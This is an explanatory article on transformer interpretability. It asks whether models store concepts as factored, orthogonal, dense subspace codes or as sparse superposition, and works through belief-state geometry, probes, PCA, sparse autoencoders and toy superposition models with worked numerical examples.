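# Do transformers represent concepts in orthogonal subspaces with dense codes inside them?

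## Background: activations, subspaces and the three parts of the claim

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that keep a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position and revise it layer by layer. These vectors are the model's activations. Anything the network has computed about the text, such as its language or whether a quotation is still open, can affect the prediction only if it reaches the last of these vectors.

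One proposal is that a transformer splits the information in its activations into separate parts, gives each part a small subspace orthogonal to the others, and uses every direction in that subspace at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Transformers learn factored representations*, using theory and small transformers trained on synthetic data. The better-known alternative is sparse superposition, in which a model represents features as nearly orthogonal directions. It has more features than dimensions, but only a few are active at a time.

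### The residual stream and its subspaces

The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. After any layer, the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

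A direction in this space is a vector of length one. The dot product of an activation with a direction measures how much of the activation lies along that direction. A subspace contains every weighted sum of a set of directions. For example, one direction gives a line, and two independent directions give a plane. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every vector in one has a dot product of zero with every vector in the other. Layers pass information to each other by addition, so they can use separate subspaces as separate channels. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traces such channels between layers and describes one in GPT-2 that occupies only three dimensions.

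In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some coordinates do stand out in practice, and they tentatively attribute this to the optimiser used in training. Still, an analyst who wants to find a concept must usually look for a direction or a subspace rather than a single coordinate.

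Much of this search relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which each feature has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. The hypothesis does not specify the angles between these directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) states that concepts may have linear directions without splitting into unique orthogonal ones.

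### Probes, principal components and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a fitted formula, Wh + b, that predicts a label or a number from an activation h. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in 2016, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses it as a baseline. That baseline computes one dot product per token position and averages the results. Shai and colleagues fit the regression version, which predicts continuous quantities.

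A good probe score shows that the information is present and linearly readable, but it shows much less about how the network arranges it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, demonstrate this with a simulation in which two hidden numbers pass through fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network. With about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovers both numbers almost perfectly even when the network is untrained. At 1,024 units, probes score nearly the same on the untrained network as on one trained with a penalty on large weights, although the two networks have very different geometries. The two numbers linearly explain 99% of the variance in the trained network's features and about 20% in the untrained network's.

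Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It takes a cloud of activations, finds the direction along which the cloud varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and continues until it has used up the space. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along these components, the first k of them explain the share

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

The effective dimension is the smallest k for which this share reaches a set level, which is 95% in the work of Shai and colleagues. In the simulation of Kutluozen and colleagues, the first two components of the trained network account for 56.6% and 43.0% of the variance, so its effective dimension is 2 although its features have 1,024 coordinates. In the untrained network, the first two account for 13.8% and 11.5%, and the rest is spread over hundreds of components. PCA's components are orthogonal by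 construction, so finding orthogonal components is no evidence that the model's concepts are orthogonal.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained on the activations of another network. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero number by a learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Each entry in the list, together with its direction, is called a latent, and the full set of directions is called a dictionary. Training typically minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries, as in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026). *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer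 transformer, and dictionaries have since grown large. Those in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, or about 43 per dimension. The method is based on the assumption that a few single directions are enough to describe any one activation, so even when a model uses every direction in a plane, an SAE will return a list of single directions.

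### The claim in three parts

Suppose the data have N parts, or factors. The claim about a transformer's activations then divides as follows.

1. **The code is factored.** The activation is a constant plus a sum of N terms, and each term depends on one factor only. The rival is a joint representation, a code for all combinations of the factors' states, whose dimension grows with the product of the factors' dimensions where that of a factored code grows with their sum.
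2. **The factor subspaces are orthogonal.** A factor subspace is the set of directions along which activations move when that factor changes. The claim is that each of these subspaces stands at right angles to every other.
3. **The code inside each subspace is dense.** Most coordinates are non-zero on most relevant inputs and vary continuously, and no other choice of axes would make most of them zero.

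A factor might have three hidden states, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 given the context so far. Because the probabilities sum to one, any two determine the third, so they can be plotted as a point inside a triangle in a plane. The point moves as the text continues. Shai and colleagues describe such arrangements as "dense in their active subspaces". They expect the planes of different factors to be at right angles to each other, but not the vectors in the same plane. Within a plane, a small angle between the vectors for two contexts means that the contexts support similar predictions.

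A factored representation can also encode order. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out that a plain sum of digit vectors would be the same for the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1. They fix this by binding each digit's vector to a vector for its position, using a tensor product, before adding. The result is still a sum over parts, where each position is a part and the digit there is its state. Zhang and McCoy note that recovering each digit exactly requires only that the position vectors be linearly independent, not that they be orthogonal.

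### Two concepts in a few dimensions

Suppose a model tracks the colour and shape of an object in a story. Let c represent the colour, from −1 (blue) to +1 (red), and s the shape, from −1 (square) to +1 (circle).

A code can be factored without being orthogonal. Suppose colour has the direction u = (1, 0), shape has the direction v = (½, √3/2), at 60 degrees to u, and the activation is cu + sv, where c and s are the values of colour and shape. Each term depends on one concept. A linear probe recovers both values without error, since s is 2/√3 times the second coordinate and c is the first coordinate minus 1/√3 times the second. The effective dimension is 2, as it would be at 90 degrees. If c and s are uncorrelated and have equal variance, PCA returns one axis halfway between u and v with 75% of the variance and another at right angles to it with 25%, and neither axis is colour or shape. Increasing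 c by 1 leaves the output of the exact shape probe unchanged but raises the plain dot product with v by ½. Whether the model's later layers would register a change in shape depends on which of these two readings they use.

Orthogonal subspaces need not have dense codes inside them. For example, suppose a four-dimensional space has one plane for colour (axes "red" and "blue") and one for shape (axes "circle" and "square"), and every object is either red or blue at some strength, never a mixture. A deep red circle sits at (1, 0, 1, 0) and a pale blue square at (0, 0.3, 0, 1). The planes are orthogonal, but each object has only one non-zero coordinate in each plane, and an SAE with four latents could reconstruct every object. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses an on/off version of this arrangement as a compositional code. If there were also objects in every shade of purple,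 points would spread over the colour plane and its code would become dense. The subspace would be the same, because density depends on which points in a subspace occur.

A dense code need not be factored. Suppose the activation is (s, c × s). Both coordinates are non-zero for almost every object and vary continuously, but the second depends on the combination of colour and shape. Turning a red circle blue moves the activation down from (1, 1) to (1, −1), while turning a red square blue moves it up from (−1, −1) to (−1, 1), so no single shift makes both objects bluer. The activation fully determines the colour, but a linear probe for colour fails on these four objects because the two red ones sit at opposite corners and no straight line separates them from the two blue ones. PCA also can't distinguish this code from the factored, orthogonal code (s, c), which puts the same four objects on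 the same four corners in a different arrangement. Olah describes a larger code of this kind, in which sixteen coloured shapes are numbered using four on/off neurons. Such codes are sometimes called "dense" too, which is easily confused with density inside the subspace of one factor.

Whether orthogonality implies factoring depends on how an analyst defines the subspaces. It does if each subspace consists of the directions along which activations move when one factor changes, and all combinations of factors occur. A change of shape then cannot alter the activation's position in the colour subspace, so that position depends on colour alone. Orthogonality does not imply factoring if the subspaces are defined by probes. Olah's "local" code has one neuron for each combination, and he notes that a probe would find "red" in it although the code has no red feature. Suppose there are two colours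 and two shapes, with neurons for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, in that order. The colour probe can use the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and the shape probe (1, −1, 1, −1). These weight vectors are orthogonal and both probes are perfect, but the code is not factored into colour and shape.

### What depends on the answer

The answer determines what an analyst should look for and how safely anyone can edit a model. A dictionary of directions is the right description if concepts are sparse single directions, but a single vector captures only part of a concept that fills a subspace. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, compared the two approaches to steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs to change its output. Acting on a concept's whole subspace produced degenerate text in 13% of cases, against 58% for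 methods that add one vector. The angles between concepts also affect whether steering one changes another. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered a model against sycophancy and lowered its sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but its warmth score fell from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth vector in the usual way raised warmth only to 30, while first changing to coordinates in which the two vectors are separate axes raised it to 42. The cause of this partial recovery is unclear. In their construction, a step along one of the new axes still adds a multiple of the original vector, so the gain may come from the size of the steps. Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that the remaining loss may also come from the traits themselves, since a less sycophantic reply can be less warm. Orthogonal subspaces would let an editor change one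 concept without knowing where the others lie, provided that later layers also keep the concepts separate.

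## Factored and joint representations

The theory of factored representations extends an earlier result about data with a single factor. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM has a set of hidden states. At each step it emits a token and either changes state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer who knows the HMM and sees only its tokens usually can't tell which state it is in, but can calculate the probability of each state. This list of probabilities, the belief state, summarises everything in the past tokens that helps predict future ones.

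### Belief states in small transformers

One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, so its belief states are points in a triangle. The points for all contexts form a fractal. In the 2024 experiments, Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional activations of the last layer to the belief states, and found a plane in which the activations formed the same fractal. The map still fit well when they used 20% of the activations to find it and the other 80% to test it. When they shuffled the belief states among the contexts, the map sent all the activations to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting.

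Experiments on Mess3 can't show whether the activations contain the belief state or only the next-token probabilities, because each is a linear function of the other. With the settings that Shai and colleagues use for independent factors in their 2026 paper, the probability of each token is 0.26 plus 0.22 times the probability of the matching hidden state. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues find linearly readable belief states in open language models prompted with HMM data. They point out that no linear probe can separate belief states from next-token probabilities when they are related this way.

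A second process in the 2024 experiments does separate them. Random-Random-XOR emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities but different predictions for later tokens. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states correlated strongly with distances between the states (R² of 0.95) but only weakly with distances between next-token probabilities (0.31). No single layer contained this geometry, so Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one vector to find it.

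Optimal prediction does not require these representations to be linear, so their linearity is an empirical finding. The same paper mentions a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the belief state linearly.

The 2024 work also raised the problem that, for natural language or a board game, the belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could represent it only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues took their results to suggest that a model with minimal loss needs as many dimensions as the smallest generator of the data has states. The 2026 paper shows that far fewer dimensions can be enough when the data come from separate factors.

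### Predictive vectors

The 2026 theory starts from a generalised hidden Markov model. This consists of a set of tokens, a space of d dimensions, a starting vector η₀ and a d × d matrix T(x) for each token x. The probability of a sequence is

P(x₁, …, x_L) = η₀ T(x₁) T(x₂) ⋯ T(x_L) **1**.

In an ordinary HMM, η₀ contains the starting probabilities of the d hidden states. The entry in row i and column j of T(x) is the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. **1** is a column of ones, which sums over the final states. A generalised model uses the same formula, but its individual entries need not be probabilities as long as the formula gives valid probabilities for whole sequences.

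This extra freedom matters because some processes have a small generalised model but no finite HMM. One example is the Bloch Walk, which supplies two of the five factors in the 2026 experiments. A three-dimensional generalised model can generate it, and its vectors lie in a disc, whereas those of Mess3 lie in a triangle. Simplex, the research organisation Shai belongs to, reports that networks trained on such processes represent the compact vectors rather than a belief over classical hidden states.

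The predictive vector after a context x₁, …, x_ℓ is

η = η₀ T(x₁) ⋯ T(x_ℓ) / (η₀ T(x₁) ⋯ T(x_ℓ) **1**).

For an ordinary HMM, the predictive vector η is the belief state. When another token x arrives, the new vector is η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**), where the denominator is the probability of x given η. For example, suppose Mess3 emits the tokens A, B and C, each most likely from a different state. With the same settings as above, the belief starts at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and moves to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) after an A. From there, a second A moves it to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), and a B moves it to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). Contexts with the same predictive vector give the same predictions for all future tokens. Normalisation removes one degree of freedom, so the vectors vary in d − 1 dimensions.

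The formula describes what the activations represent, not how the network calculates it. The formula processes tokens one at a time, whereas a transformer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 does the calculation. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, adds a separate contribution for each earlier token. Each step back multiplies the contribution by a constant ratio, which is 0.55 for the settings used here. The summed contributions form a fractal whose shape differs from the true belief geometry. The rest of the layer, which acts on each position separately, then reshapes this fractal into something close to the true geometry.

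### Conditional independence and the direct sum

Suppose the generator has N factors, and factor n has a latent space of dimension d_n. In general, a predictive vector for the whole system needs an entry for every combination of the factors' states. Shai and colleagues use the tensor product to describe the special case in which it does not. The tensor product of two vectors contains each entry of the first multiplied by each entry of the second, so (a, b) ⊗ (c, d) = (ac, ad, bc, bd). The tensor product of matrices is built in the same way.

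Shai and colleagues define a generator as conditionally independent if the matrix of every token is a tensor product of one matrix per factor:

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ T_N(x).

Once the observer has seen x, its effect on the belief about one factor does not depend on the state of any other.

A product state is a predictive vector of the form η₁ ⊗ η₂ ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ η_N. In a product state, knowing the state of one factor would not change the probabilities for the others. The paper's proposition is that a conditionally independent generator turns product states into product states. The proof takes one line of algebra for two factors, and more factors work the same way:

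(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = η₁T₁ ⊗ η₂T₂.

The normalising constant also splits into a product, so each factor's vector updates without reference to the others. This holds exactly only if the system begins in a product state. Shai and colleagues add that such updates generally bring a correlated starting vector closer to a product state over time.

The theorem shows that a linear map can store every product state without loss as a direct sum, with the vectors η₁, …, η_N in separate coordinates. To find the probability that factor 1 is in a given state, the map adds up the probabilities of all combinations that include that state. Each η_n has one redundant coordinate because its probabilities sum to one, and the map drops it. Multiplying the factors' vectors together recovers the joint vector.

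The map from the factored code back to the joint code is not linear. A linear probe on the factored code can recover the probability that factor 1 is in its first state, but in general it can't recover the probability that factors 1 and 2 are both in their first states, because that probability is a product of two coordinates. A linear probe on the joint code can recover both probabilities.

This yields the two dimension counts:

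- joint representation: d₁ × d₂ × ⋯ × d_N − 1
- factored representation: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + ⋯ + (d_N − 1)

A joint code for N three-state factors needs 3^N − 1 dimensions, while a factored code needs 2N. The five factors in the 2026 experiments would take up 242 dimensions in a joint code and 10 in a factored code. With six three-state factors, a joint code would need 728 dimensions, almost all of GPT-2's 768. With seven, it would need 2,186, while a factored code would need 14.

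A joint code has the larger number of dimensions even if the factors are completely independent. Product states form a curved surface that has only as many dimensions as the factored code but bends through every dimension of the joint space. PCA measures the dimension of the flat space that contains the points, so it would give the larger number for a network that stored joint vectors. The two codes contain the same information in this case, but their dimensions under PCA differ, so dimension can reveal which one a network uses.

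### Two factors with two states each

The smallest example in the 2026 paper has two factors with two states each. Suppose the belief about the first factor is (0.8, 0.2) and the belief about the second is (0.3, 0.7). The joint vector is

(0.8, 0.2) ⊗ (0.3, 0.7) = (0.24, 0.56, 0.06, 0.14),

with entries for the combinations 1-1, 1-2, 2-1 and 2-2. It varies in three dimensions, because its four entries sum to one. The factored code needs only one coordinate per factor. Shai and colleagues use half the difference between the two probabilities, which gives ½(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 and ½(0.3 − 0.7) = −0.2. All possible beliefs fit in a square that runs from −½ to ½ on each side, and this one is at (0.3, −0.2).

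The example also illustrates the proposition. In state 1, each factor always emits a 1, and half the time it moves to state 2. In state 2, half the time it emits a 0 and returns to state 1, and otherwise it emits a 1 and stays. (The half is one choice of the paper's free parameters.) The network receives only a single token that stands for the pair of bits. When the token for 1-1 arrives, the first factor's belief becomes (0.40, 0.50) before normalisation and the second's becomes (0.15, 0.50). The tensor product of these is (0.06, 0.20, 0.075, 0.25). Applying the 4 × 4 matrix for that token to the joint vector gives the same result. After normalisation, the point in the square moves from (0.3, −0.2) to about (−0.06, −0.27). A network that kept only the two coordinates could make this update exactly.

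The factored code cannot represent correlations between the factors. For example, under the joint vector (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), the two factors are certain to be in matching states, but either state is equally likely. Each factor on its own has the belief (0.5, 0.5), so the factored coordinates are (0, 0). The uniform vector (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), under which the factors are independent, also has factored coordinates (0, 0). The two vectors differ in the joint code's third dimension. Any two joint vectors that give the same beliefs about the separate factors differ only by a multiple of (1, −1, −1, 1), which is the direction the factored code discards.

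Shai and colleagues measure the loss by the total correlation,

C(η) = D(η ‖ η₁ ⊗ η₂ ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ η_N),

where each η_n is the belief about factor n alone and D is the relative entropy, the average number of extra bits it costs to use the second distribution when the first is correct. With two factors this is their mutual information. In the correlated example, each combination that can occur has probability ½ under the true belief and ¼ under the product of the separate beliefs, so the loss is log₂ 2, or one bit. How much of this affects prediction depends on the tokens. If the next token revealed both states, a model with only the factored coordinates would spread its prediction over four tokens when only two were possible, and its loss would be one bit too high. If the tokens revealed less about the states, the cost would be smaller.

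### Which dependencies allow lossless factoring

Conditional independence is weaker than independence and permits chains in which later factors depend on what earlier factors emit. With two factors, the matrix for a token that combines the outputs z₁ and z₂ is T₁(z₁) ⊗ T₂(z₂ | z₁). For example, the first factor's output might select which of three versions of Mess3 the second factor runs at that step. The matrix is still a tensor product because the token reveals z₁, so the observer knows which version applied. According to Shai and colleagues, the same holds for any loop-free network of such dependencies.

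In such a chain, beliefs about the two factors can be correlated across contexts. Contexts that make one state of the first factor likely may also tend to make a certain state of the second likely. This doesn't prevent lossless factoring, which requires only that the belief within each single context be a product state. However, Shai and colleagues note that the two factors can already be correlated before any token arrives if the first factor's output changes how often the second visits each of its states in the long run. Starting the process in a product state avoids this.

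If the second factor depended on the first factor's hidden state rather than its output, the factoring would usually fail. The observer would not know which version of the second factor had applied, so its belief about the second factor would depend on its uncertainty about the first.

Factoring also works when factors influence each other in a loop, provided all outputs are visible. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Beliefs in feedback* for two agents whose actions serve as each other's inputs. The joint matrix is again a tensor product, as long as the state of one factor includes that agent's latest action. If each agent has three hidden states and the second has three possible actions, the joint code needs 26 dimensions and the factored code 10. When an agent's actions are missing from the data, the matrix for each visible token becomes a sum of tensor products, one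 for each action that might have occurred, which is generally not itself a tensor product. Hiding actions can also increase the number of dimensions needed for exact prediction. In one process Ehrlich and colleagues constructed, it rises from 8 with all actions visible to about 22 with one agent's actions hidden.

Noise that affects the whole token breaks conditional independence for the same reason. Suppose two factors each have two equally likely states, and each factor's output identifies its state. A channel transmits the combined token correctly half the time and otherwise substitutes one of the four tokens at random. When the observer receives the token for both factors being in state 1, either both halves are informative or neither is, and the observer can't tell which. The belief about the joint state is (0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125). The marginal belief for each factor is (0.75, 0.25),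 and the product of the marginals is (0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.0625), so the factored code loses about 0.07 bits.

The loss comes from noise corrupting both halves of the token together, not from noise itself. If the channel scrambled each half independently with probability 0.5, the separate beliefs would still be (0.75, 0.25), but the joint belief would be exactly their product. In the 2026 experiments, the whole token passes through a noisy channel, and the loss grows with the noise. When errors are rare, the predictive vectors stay close to the product states, so little information is lost.

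Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of tokens is equivalent to some pair of agents in feedback. A factoring of this kind therefore always exists, but it saves dimensions only if the agents are small. The same data may also factor in more than one way, and they leave open which factoring a transformer would use. So an analyst who looks for one set of factors and does not find it has not shown that the network lacks a factored representation.

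### The Factored World Hypothesis and the reach of the theorem

The theorem shows that a cheap code is available. A network with enough room could still store the joint vector. The Factored World Hypothesis, as Shai and colleagues formulate it, is that transformers "have an inductive bias toward factored representations", which they arrange in low-dimensional orthogonal subspaces. An inductive bias is a tendency of an architecture and its training to reach some solutions rather than others. The hypothesis leads to three predictions:

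1. Activations concentrate in as many dimensions as the factored code needs.
2. These dimensions divide into one subspace per factor, and the subspaces are orthogonal.
3. Both properties hold even when the network has room for the joint code, and even when the factored code loses information.

The third goes furthest beyond the theorem, because it means a network may learn a factored code even when doing so reduces its accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, transformers trained on noisy tokens do approach the factored dimension count early in training, and their representations use more dimensions later.

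Shai and colleagues argue that training puts extreme pressure on large models to factor their representations, because a joint code for so many parts could not fit in the residual stream. This is a good argument against a joint code, but it gives no reason to expect the factors to lie in orthogonal subspaces.

The subspaces in the theorem are orthogonal because Shai and colleagues construct the code by giving each factor its own coordinates, and separate coordinates are at right angles. If c is the resulting code and A is any invertible matrix, then cA has the same number of dimensions and contains the same information. The earlier example of colour and shape at 60 degrees is one such skewed code. Each factor's vector still updates on its own in any code of this kind. The theorem would still hold with skewed subspaces in place of orthogonal ones, so the first prediction could succeed even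 if the second fails.

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate linear readout does not imply orthogonal subspaces. However, one of their two tests compares the sum of the factors' dimensions with the dimension of all the subspaces combined, and they take equality to show that the subspaces are orthogonal. Equality implies only that the subspaces are linearly independent, as the colour and shape directions are at 60 degrees. Evidence for orthogonality has to come from measuring the angles, as their other test does, or from a separate reason for a network to prefer orthogonal subspaces.

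The data do not fix the angles inside a factor's subspace either. Replacing η₀ with η₀A, each T(x) with A⁻¹T(x)A and **1** with A⁻¹**1** gives a generalised model with the same sequence probabilities, but A stretches or skews its predictive vectors. The theory therefore predicts a factor's geometry only up to a linear transformation. A linear regression cannot test more than this, because the fitted map can undo any such distortion.

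A factored code needs enough dimensions to represent all the factors at once, whether or not their subspaces are orthogonal. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, at most 384 three-state factors could have linearly independent planes. With more factors, some combination of changes in the others would move the activations in the same way as a change in one, and no linear probe could read every factor correctly in all contexts.

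## Sparse superposition and the orthogonal subspaces it can produce

A factored code with separate planes runs out of room once the planes fill the space. Sparse superposition gets past this limit by letting the directions of its features overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, describe an activation h in such a code as

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ,

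where wⱼ is the direction of feature j and at most k of the strengths x₁, …, xₙ are above zero. The number of active features k is much smaller than the dimension d, and d is much smaller than n.

If the directions have length one, the dot product of h with wᵢ equals xᵢ plus a term xⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ) for every other active feature j. These extra terms are the interference. They are all zero when all directions are orthogonal, which is impossible when n exceeds d.

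In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, two on/off features stored in one dimension. One feature adds 1 to the activation and the other subtracts 1. A decoder reads the first feature by applying a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves others unchanged. It reads the second by flipping the sign and then applying the ReLU. Both readings are correct unless both features are on, in which case the activation is zero and both features read as off. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, this happens in 0.25% of contexts. The total squared error then averages 0.005, against 0.05 for a code that stores one feature and always assumes the other is off. The advantage disappears when each feature is on half the time. The ReLU is necessary because a linear decoder can explain at most half the variance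 of either feature, however rare the features are.

### The 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can produce such codes. Their toy model compresses n features into fewer dimensions and tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

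With five features, two dimensions and every feature always active, the model learns orthogonal directions for the two most important features and drops the other three. When the features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, it keeps all five and arranges their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring ones have a cosine of −0.81. When one feature is active, two of the other four therefore get weak positive readings and two get strong negative ones. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias reduces the positive ones. The bias also lowers the active feature's own reading, so the model learns longer direction vectors to compensate. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never improves the network's performance, and it learns the principal components.

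Sparsity matters because the ReLU filters interference best when one feature is active alone. Elhage and colleagues split the expected loss by the number of active features. As the sparsity S approaches 1, inputs with two or more active features become so rare that the loss depends almost entirely on inputs with one or none. Storing an extra feature then adds little loss from interference and reduces the loss whenever that feature occurs.

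### How many features can be stored and read

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of their directions, and linearly accessible if a fixed linear probe for each feature recovers its value within a set tolerance. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, show that about k log(n/k) dimensions are enough for linear representation alone if the decoder can solve an optimisation problem for each input.

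Linear accessibility requires more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log n dimensions are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the dimension. The lower bound also holds for probes with a bias and an activation function, so adding a single ReLU does not change the scaling. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar limit for a ReLU decoder, which can identify every possible set of active features only when the sets contain at most about √d features.

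These results require the probes to work for every combination of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks only that they work with high probability for a given active set when the directions are random. Without noise, the condition is

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ),

where ε is the tolerance and δ the probability of failure. In 4,096 dimensions, with a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula allows about 650 million features if 20 are active. It allows about 129,000 if 30 are active and only about 1,800 if 40 are. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the real limits may be higher, but the steep decline shows how much superposition depends on sparsity.

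Near-orthogonal feature directions are the simplest way to keep interference low, but there are others. Garg and colleagues point out that a feature's direction must be nearly orthogonal to the probes for other features, not to those features' own directions. They construct codes in which many features have highly correlated directions, but linear probes still recover each one. The colour and shape directions at 60 degrees work the same way.

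### Orthogonal groups with more features than dimensions

The toy model does not always spread its features evenly through the space. Elhage and colleagues trained it on 400 equally important features with 30 dimensions, and measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the feature's column of W and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length one. Dᵢ is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others. In the trained models, the values clustered at a few fractions. These included ½, for two features pointing in opposite directions along a line, ⅔, for three features in a triangle, and ⅖, for five in a pentagon. Others matched solids, such as ¾ for a tetrahedron.

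The fractions show that features form small groups. Each group has its own subspace of one, two or three dimensions, orthogonal to the subspaces of the other groups, so features interfere only within their group. Geometers call this arrangement a tegum product. If every group were a pentagon of five features in a plane, 30 dimensions would contain 15 orthogonal planes and 75 features.

Orthogonal subspaces are therefore no evidence against superposition. The arrangement inside a subspace can look the same too, because three features in the toy model can form a triangle in a plane, and so can the three corner states of a factor with three hidden states. The two cases differ in what the points between the corners mean. Shi and colleagues note that three separate features in a triangle sum to zero when all are active at equal strength, so no decoder can distinguish this from no feature being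 active. The probabilities of three hidden states avoid this problem because they sum to one, so only one set of probabilities lies at the centre. An analyst who finds such a plane has to check which points occur in it and what they predict.

It is uncertain how general these groups are. Elhage and colleagues call their geometric results almost too elegant to be true and suspect that the results partly reflect the toy model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that efficient codes generally split into orthogonal blocks. However, its toy model, which uses a quadratic activation instead of the ReLU, always produces one large block and therefore has no separate subspaces.

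### Why the groups form

*Toy Models and Tegum Products* (Jermyn, 2022) explains the groups as a choice between few strong interferences and many weak ones. Suppose a model divides d dimensions into q orthogonal subspaces and puts n/q features in each. Most pairs of features become exactly orthogonal, and the number of interfering pairs falls to about n²/(2q). However, each subspace has fewer dimensions for its features, so the remaining pairs overlap more.

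The better choice depends on how the loss grows with the overlap. Suppose the loss from a pair is proportional to its cosine raised to the power α. When α is small, even a weak overlap adds substantial loss, so it is best to have many small subspaces and few interfering pairs. When α is large, the largest overlaps cause most of the loss, and a single large subspace is best. Jermyn first derived a formula for the best q, but a reader's question exposed an approximation that failed when overlaps were large. A numerical calculation for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions replaced the formula. The best number of subspaces fell as α rose, reaching one when α was slightly above 2.

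This also explains why the toy model's subspaces become larger as features become sparser. When features are very sparse, negative biases remove weak interference, so only strong interference adds to the loss, which corresponds to a large α.

In the comments, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote that the groups had at first seemed wasteful to him because they give up much of the freedom to spread features out. He compared two ways of fitting 1,000 vectors into 100 dimensions. The vectors can spread over all 100, or 500 can go in the first 50 dimensions and 500 in the rest, which makes 250,000 pairs orthogonal. Nanda guessed that total interference follows something like a conservation law. A bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues makes this exact for squared cosines. For n vectors of length one in d dimensions, the squared cosines of all pairs add up to at least n(n − d)/(2d).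 This minimum is 4,500 for the undivided arrangement and 2,250 for each half of the divided one, so the totals are equal. The typical cosine is about 0.095 in the undivided arrangement, while in the divided one it is zero for half the pairs and about 0.134 for the others. A loss that adds up squared cosines would be the same for both, which fits Jermyn's finding that the best arrangement switches near α = 2.

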